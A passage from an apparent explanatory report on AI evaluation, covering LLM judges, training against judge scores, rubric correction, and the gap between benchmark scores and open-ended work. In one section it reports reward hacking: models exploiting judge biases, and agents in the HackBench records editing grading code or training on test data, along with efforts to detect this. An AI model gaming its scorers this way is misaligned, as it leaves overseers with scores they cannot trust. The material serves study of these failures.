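Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Facts to Insights*, had much better results with a judge of role-play. They tested whether models playing a character could interpret details scattered through a long conversation history. In one example, the user asks why Ms. Zhang has been avoiding community activities. The history mentions her treatment for tuberculosis and neighbours who have kept away from her, and the intended explanation is that she fears stigma.

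GPT-5.1 rated the answers from 1 to 5. On a sample of 200 questions, its ratings correlated with those of two people at 0.82 and 0.84, nearly as high as the 0.88 correlation between the two people's ratings.

This result is compatible with the weaker results for long role-play, where a judge may have to detect that a character's voice has faded over a hundred replies. Here the history could be very long, but the judge had to rate only one answer, and each question called for a particular interpretation.

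LLM judges can also do well when people largely agree with one another. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), human raters agreed at an average kappa of 0.80 on 1,994 items, and 27 of 54 judges reached a comparable level. One was Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model, so a judge doesn't always have to be among the strongest models.

### When the score becomes a training target

Developers also use scores to choose the best of many outputs, or to train a model to produce higher-scoring ones. Either use can make a fairly good judge much less trustworthy.

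Selection alone favours the judge's mistakes. Suppose the true quality of a model's stories varies with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the judge's random error has a standard deviation of 1.5. If both follow a normal distribution, the share of a high score that reflects real quality is, on average:

1² / (1² + 1.5²) = 0.31

A story that scores 3 points above average is therefore likely to be only about 0.9 points better than average. The rest is luck, because the highest-scoring story tends to be one that the judge overrated.

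Training on a judge's scores makes the overrating worse, because the model can learn to produce whatever the judge overrates. In the DynSess role-play study, the version of a model trained on the judge's session scores got the judge's highest overall score, but people ranked it third. Li and colleagues had to specify a length for each section because models without a limit wrote sections two or three times as long as the originals, which tended to raise their rubric scores.

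Agents can also interfere with the scoring itself, for example by editing the grading code or training on the test data. For the HackBench benchmark, Li and colleagues collected 169 records of AI research runs that contained such cheating. Models had inserted the cheating into 128 of the records, because agents rarely cheated when told not to. The median record had 264 commands, only one of which was a cheat.

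The researchers asked other models to find the offending commands. The best, Claude Opus 5, had an F1 score of 65%, a measure that penalizes both missed cheats and false alarms. A second model is therefore useful for detecting cheating but far from sufficient.

### Correcting a rubric with expert writing

*Aligning Autoresearch* also tests a possible remedy for rubrics that prefer AI text. No expert edited the rubrics. The correction came from existing expert writing, which the researchers assumed was better than the models' attempts. For paper sections, the method worked as follows:

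1. A model writes a replacement for a missing section of a published paper.
2. Another prompt generates a rubric for the section, and a judge scores both the human and the AI version.
3. An optimising model receives the scores and the cases where the AI version won, then revises the prompt that generates the rubrics.
4. The cycle repeats, and the researchers keep the prompt that most favours the human versions.

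A small experiment with 13 papers used new rubrics that rewarded economy and careful selection instead of coverage. Under these rubrics, the average score of the human-written sections rose from 3.4 to 5.0, while the average for the AI-written sections fell from 7.6 to 2.7.

A method that searches for any difference between human and AI text could learn to detect authorship instead of quality. The researchers told the optimising model to avoid superficial signs of authorship and checked the result on papers of different quality. Human authors outscored GPT-5.6 by 1.39 points on high-quality papers but by only 0.37 on low-quality ones, which suggests the rubrics measure quality to some extent. However, the researchers didn't have readers compare the human sections with the AI ones, so their assumption that the human versions were better remains untested.

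They then trained Qwen3.5-27B, a fairly small model from Alibaba, to score well on the corrected rubrics. After each round of training, they produced new rubrics aimed at the model's remaining faults. The table shows its scores on three sets of rubrics, scaled so that the human authors score 10.

| Model | First rubrics | Second rubrics | Third rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.1 | 10.4 | 8.4 |
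| After training on the first set | 11.0 | 7.0 | 8.4 |
| After training on the first two sets | 11.3 | 10.4 | 9.6 |

After the first round of training, the model scored much higher on the rubrics used for training, much lower on the second set and the same on the third. An evaluator with only the first set would have concluded that the model now wrote better than the experts. The second round reversed the loss and improved the score on the third set, which the researchers never used for training. The gain on the third set is better evidence of real progress, although the same procedure produced all three sets.

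### The 19-to-1 result

The researchers also applied the method to fiction. The model received a story that stopped in the middle of a scene and had to continue it in the author's style. Training raised its rubric score from 2.8 to 8.2. The human authors scored 10, and the best other model, Claude Opus 5, scored 6.8. The researchers preferred the trained model's continuation to the untrained model's in 19 of 20 blind comparisons.

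With 20 pairs, the true preference rate could plausibly be from 75% to nearly 100%, so the improvement is very unlikely to be due to chance. The rubrics evidently rewarded something these readers also valued. The readers noticed, for instance, that the untrained model often used clichéd similes.

But the result doesn't show that the model writes as well as a professional author, because the comparison included no human-written continuations. It also doesn't show that the model writes better than Claude Opus 5, which scored lower on rubrics that had been used to train the model. Before training, Qwen3.5-27B had the lowest rubric score of all the models, so it was a weak baseline. The readers had also designed the method, and they judged continuations of scenes, not whole novels. A stronger test would have independent readers compare the trained model's continuations with those by Claude Opus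 5 and the original authors.

Training also changed the prose in ways the rubric score didn't reflect. The average sentence grew from 13 words to 27, compared with 17 in the human continuations. The researchers then added a reward for matching the human versions on simple text statistics, such as sentence length and punctuation. This brought the average sentence down to 20 words and left the rubric score at 8.2. Text statistics are poor measures of quality by themselves, but here they revealed a change that the LLM judge missed.

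The method worked less well on Wikipedia articles, where the model's score rose only from 2.7 to 4.0, while GPT-5.6 scored 8.9. The researchers partly blame the judge used in training. The choice of judge also affected the fiction results. With the corrected rubrics, three of the four judges scored human fiction above AI fiction on average, but Qwen3.5-27B, the weakest judge, still scored the AI fiction higher.

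### Using human judgement and tests where they count most

Another approach is to accept that the judge is biased and measure the bias. People score a small random sample of the works, and the evaluator uses their scores to correct the judge's average:

corrected average = judge's average on all works + average of (human score − judge's score) on the sample

If a judge gives 1,000 stories an average of 8.0, and people score 50 of them an average of 1.5 points lower than the judge does, the corrected average is 6.5. This correction removes the bias on average, and having the judge score more stories makes the estimate more precise without adding bias. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) applies this idea to systems that rank documents.

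In the earlier example, this would correct for the judge's bias toward the weaker system. If people scored 50 works from each system and the judge scored many more, the corrected averages would rank the systems correctly about 95% of the time. For novels, however, having each of those 100 books read once would cost about $40,000. With ten books per system, the cost falls to $8,000, but the chance of a correct ranking falls to about 77%.

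The sample must also come from the systems being tested. The Remote Labor Index's automated judge was calibrated on older models' work but still overstated newer models' success. And if crowdworkers rate the sample, the correction will bring the judge closer to their opinions, which may not be the ones the evaluator needs.

A panel of small LLM judges is cheaper to run than one large judge, and *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* cites a study in which a panel drawn from different model families also matched human raters better. But a panel can only average out biases that its members don't share. If they all prefer familiar, fluent AI prose, adding more judges with the same preference won't correct the scores.

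Replacing a programmatic test with an LLM judge can do harm. In another experiment in *Aligning Autoresearch*, the researchers generated conversations about programming problems to train a small model, Qwen3.5-4B. They wanted problems that this model usually failed and a stronger model usually solved, and they found these by running both models' solutions.

In a second version, an LLM judge compared the solutions with the correct answers instead of running them. Before training, the small model solved 36.8% of problems on a separate programming benchmark. Training on the problems selected with tests raised this to 42.8%, while training on those selected by the judge lowered it to 28.0%. Giving the judge the correct answers was not enough, because a program can look right and still fail when it runs.

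## What the gap between benchmark scores and open-ended work shows

Hong reported that even the top two models on the Epoch Capabilities Index fell short of Epoch AI's standard for its employees. Results like this cast doubt on the common inference that a model with high scores on many benchmarks is generally competent, but they don't show where that inference goes wrong.

"Generally competent" also needs a definition. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people can do with a computer. Mollick considers Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" at that level. The model still falls well behind people in parts of many tasks, but these gaps are harder to describe now that they are no longer simple errors.

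### The steps from scores to competence

To conclude from benchmark scores that a model is generally competent, we have to assume five things:

1. The scores reflect ability. They may not if the model saw the answers in training, or if its developer trained it for the test, which Hong and colleagues compare to teaching a student to the SAT.
2. Each benchmark measures the ability it is supposed to measure. Software tests, for example, miss much of what maintainers care about.
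3. High scores on different benchmarks come from a shared ability. A developer who trained a model separately on maths, coding and law could raise all three scores without improving anything else.
4. The shared ability extends to work that benchmarks don't cover, including work with no answer key.
5. The ability is high enough for the job. Hong and colleagues point out that benchmarks often compare the newest models with older ones instead of with people.

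### How well benchmark scores predict other results

Benchmarks seem to measure something in common. Epoch AI compared 17 of them and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, so two benchmarks typically put about three-quarters of model pairs in the same order. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for those in different categories.

Some of this agreement only reflects progress over time, because models released years apart differ on almost any task, as Epoch AI also notes. Suppose three models from 2024 and three from 2026 take a maths test and a writing test. The newer models all beat the older ones on both, but within each generation, the better a model is at maths, the worse it is at writing. Spearman's rho across all six models is still 0.54. Using the maths scores to choose the best writer among the 2026 models would select the worst one.

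A composite score can hide differences between models in specific domains. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. Astra set a record of 170 for mathematics but scored 164 on software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167.

All these figures compare benchmarks with other benchmarks. No published study appears to have measured how well a composite index predicts results on open-ended work across many models, so the evidence is indirect. When Epoch tested six models on its own work in October, Astra and Fable 5.1 did best, and the same two models led the index. That match would happen by chance one time in 15. But both models' work still fell short, so the index may predict which model is better without predicting whether it is good enough. In METR's software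 study, time horizons measured by tests and by maintainers had a rank correlation of about 0.46, but with only five models the true value could be anywhere from below zero to nearly 1.

Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents. They expect progress on all three benchmarks to correlate with real usefulness, but they think the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could take over a whole profession.

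### Benchmarks favour what is easy to check

One explanation for the gap is that benchmarks overstate competence because their designers choose tasks they can score. Developers can also train models on such tasks, since software can check every attempt, and models then improve fastest on the kind of work that benchmarks contain.

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts how large this advantage could become by the end of 2026. The forecast is that models will have a 50% time horizon of years to decades on fairly difficult software tasks that are easy to verify and need few new ideas, but a horizon of only hours or days at 90% reliability.

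Gary Marcus, a scientist and prominent critic of generative AI, applies the same explanation to mathematics. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof has 17.4 million lines of Lean. Marcus (2026) points out in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* that the work relied on Lean and on mathlib, a library of over two million lines of formal mathematics that people had built over years. Medicine and business have nothing comparable. He compares the proof to the chess computer Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Garry Kasparov, which didn't generalise to much else.

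The comparison with Deep Blue is imperfect because it could only play chess, while Claude also writes software and prose. The explanation must therefore be that training improved a general model much more in some areas than in others, not that the models are specialised machines. The correlation of 0.68 between categories suggests that some of the improvement carries over from one area to another.

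### Agents lack context, feedback and good scaffolds

Another explanation is that the models are capable enough, but evaluators don't give them what a human worker would have. The Center for AI Safety got much higher automation rates on the Remote Labor Index when it tested newer models with stronger scaffolds. Running the 2025 models in the newer scaffolds would help show how much of the increase came from the models and how much from the scaffolds.

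If this explanation is right, easy checking matters mainly because it gives an agent feedback. A programming agent can run the tests and correct its mistakes, while an agent writing an article usually gets no feedback until it has finished. An editor's comments should then help the writing agent much as a failed test helps the programming agent.

In February 2026, Anson Ho of Epoch AI had Claude Opus 4.5 analyse data and write an article about the results. The article looked fine on the surface, but it had so many style and accuracy problems that Ho would rather have rewritten it from scratch. He gave a 5% chance that a model would manage this task by the end of 2026, even with two rounds of comments from staff. In October, Hong and colleagues gave Fable 5.1 many examples of Epoch's graphic style, but it still produced a cluttered chart, while an Epoch designer made a clean, simple one.

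Each round of feedback on open-ended work also takes an editor's time. Even if context and feedback could close the gap, it would probably close more slowly where only people can provide them.

80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* calls the nature of the gap between clean and messy work one of the four biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting. It describes a real café and a shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* expects more tests of this kind, perhaps as repeated case studies. An AI manager in a real café can gather context much as a human manager would, but a single café could fail because of its location or rent rather than its management.

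### Open-ended tests may be poor measures

The gap may also come partly from the open-ended tests, whose scores depend on taste, effort and judges' habits as well as ability. Unreliable scores make two tests look less related than they are:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test A × reliability of test B)

Suppose the true correlation between models' ability on a benchmark and their ability to write stories is 0.80. If the benchmark's reliability is 0.95 and the reliability of readers' ratings is 0.40, the observed correlation will be 0.80 × √(0.95 × 0.40) = 0.49. The drop comes mostly from disagreement among readers, but a researcher might wrongly conclude that the benchmark is a poor guide to writing ability.

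This explanation works best for fiction and research proposals, where competent judges often want different things. It doesn't explain failures that no competent judge would dispute, such as missing or corrupted files. The maintainers' strictness alone doesn't explain METR's result either, since the gap remained after METR allowed for how often they rejected human patches. And if AI's failures on open-ended tests are a matter of taste, its successes, such as readers preferring AI stories in blind comparisons, may be too.

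*A long-novel coordinate system, used in reverse*, an essay by an engineering student, argues that failures in AI-written novels point to broader limits. An unreliable narrator, for example, requires the writer to keep track of both what happened and what the narrator believes happened, and the student finds that models confuse the two. If so, the weakness could matter outside fiction, because a teacher also has to keep track of a pupil's mistaken beliefs. But the evidence is mostly the student's own reading. The essay also suggests that some structural faults arise because models learn from finished books, which rarely show the decisions that shaped them. That cause would be less fundamental, since developers could try to add such decisions to the training data.

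### The Marcus–Brundage bet

In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, a bet published on 30 December 2024, Marcus and Miles Brundage tried to define general competence by listing ten tasks. Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, was optimistic about AI progress. He and Marcus agreed that an AI able to do eight of the tasks would be strong evidence of AGI.

If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. At those odds, Brundage's side is worth taking only if his chance of winning is above 91% (20,000 / 22,000). An early forecast by 54 people on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* put that chance at 17%.

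A panel of judges acceptable to both men will decide, and it can take months and consult anyone it likes. Ten completely separate systems would not count, but some tailoring to each task is fine. The panel will consider whether a task is feasible with modest resources, such as $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks, so a task can count even if nobody has tried it.

The tasks differ in how the panel could settle them:

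| What would settle it | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Mostly tests with a definite result | Convert published proofs into a form a computer can check; write bug-free programs of more than 10,000 lines; learn almost any new video game within hours and solve puzzles in it |
| Facts, plus some judgement | Follow a new film and know when to laugh; understand a new novel; write engaging obituaries without invented facts; write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases |
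| A ruling on quality | Write Pulitzer-caliber books; write Oscar-caliber screenplays; make Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries |

The first two rows contain only seven tasks, so Brundage can't win without at least one of the three that depend on the word "caliber".

The proof task has a precise test. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about the original wording, the bettors specified 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, all of which the AI must convert into formal proofs. The papers may rely only on results that are already in formal libraries, or that the AI can derive from them with limited extra reading. Someone must still confirm that each formal statement means the same as the theorem in the paper, but a computer checks the rest. The test is severe, since a system that succeeds on 95% of papers would pass only 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36% of the time, but different judges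 should nearly always reach the same verdict.

The judges would first have to decide what "Pulitzer-caliber" means. It could mean good enough to win, good enough to be a finalist, or as good as the weakest past winner. The prize doesn't provide a fixed standard. In 2012 the Pulitzer board gave no award for fiction, although its jury had nominated three books.

The panel could ask critics to compare an AI novel with recent finalists without telling them which is which, but the critics might already know the finalists or recognise the AI's style. The panel would also have to decide how much prompting counts as "little or no human involvement", and whether one excellent book out of a thousand attempts is enough. Two careful judges could reach opposite verdicts on the same book.

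### Where the ten tasks stand

The latest tally from either bettor appears to be Marcus's from the end of 2025, when he wrote that no system had solved more than four of the tasks, "or maybe any". In *2025 in AI predictions*, Taylor agreed that AI couldn't do four, but thought it could perhaps pass the reading-comprehension task. Both assessments are now out of date.

Proof conversion is probably the most achievable. Models that can produce millions of lines of valid Lean have much of the necessary ability, though the Riemann proof is not the 20-paper test. Understanding a new novel also looks achievable, because recent models are much better at following long books. Models can now do very large software jobs, but the bet requires them to produce bug-free code reliably, which is much harder than succeeding half the time.

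The Riemann proof also shows how much the Nobel task depends on interpretation. The task allows little or no human involvement, but Marcus says that Alpöge guided the work extensively over months. The judges would also have to decide whether a mathematical proof is a scientific discovery, and whether this one is paradigm-shifting, given Marcus's argument that nobody has yet drawn general lessons from it.

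The two writing tasks look further off, judging by the complaints of AutoFiction's readers, although stronger models have come out since.

### Cotra's ten predictions for 2026

Ajeya Cotra's predictions use more concrete standards. In January 2026 she named five tasks she thought AI had about an 80% chance of being able to do by the end of the year, and five harder ones she gave about a 20% chance. She scored the predictions in August on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026).

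| Area | 80% prediction | Status in August | 20% prediction | Status in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Met | Match a top player with 50 hours' practice at Slay the Spire 2 | Not met |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party for about 20 | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 | Clearly not met |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a ten-minute film that could pass for a festival entry | Not met |
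| Designing games | Make a two-hour visual novel as good as the trashiest ones on sale | Probably met | Make a ten-hour text adventure as good as *Counterfeit Monkey* | Not met |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Met | Write a paper fit for a top journal or conference | Ambiguous |

The Olympiad result was the only one that needed almost no interpretation, because several AI systems got perfect scores. For Pokémon, Cotra had to choose a measure of skill. Claude Opus 4.7 beat *Pokémon Red* in May after about 112,000 steps over several months, and Claude Fable beat *Pokémon FireRed* in June in about 50 hours. Cotra thinks 50 hours is not far from how long a ten-year-old would take, and that the model learned the game with much less computation than a child's brain uses.

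The birthday party was harder to settle because there was no public record of an AI organising one. An agent seemed able to do each part, but it might need more setup and money than anyone would spend on a child's party. The original post on Planned Obsolescence allowed spending roughly what it would cost to pay a person for the same task, and left untestable cases to the judgement of Cotra's well-informed friends. The lack of evidence is more informative for weddings, because businesses would profit from planning them automatically and Cotra would expect to have heard about it.

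Two models, Fable and Sol, helped Cotra with the scoring, and Fable was sometimes too generous. It first counted the four-minute film as done, but when Cotra asked for the best examples, the models found only simpler scenes, such as fish swimming. Fable also assumed that an AI had probably organised a birthday party but that nobody had reported it, while Sol and Cotra were more doubtful.

The prediction about the mathematics paper was ambiguous for a different reason. By August, AI agents had found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions, and formal proof checkers had verified them. But several people told Cotra that agents couldn't explain the results well enough to write the paper on their own. She considers the prediction "beaten in spirit" because she had mainly been thinking about the mathematics, but she says the writing might still fall short at the end of the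 year.

Cotra estimates that AI is reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than she predicted. Mathematics is well ahead, while logistics and video are roughly on schedule. She notes that she chose the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which makes them easier for AI than most work.
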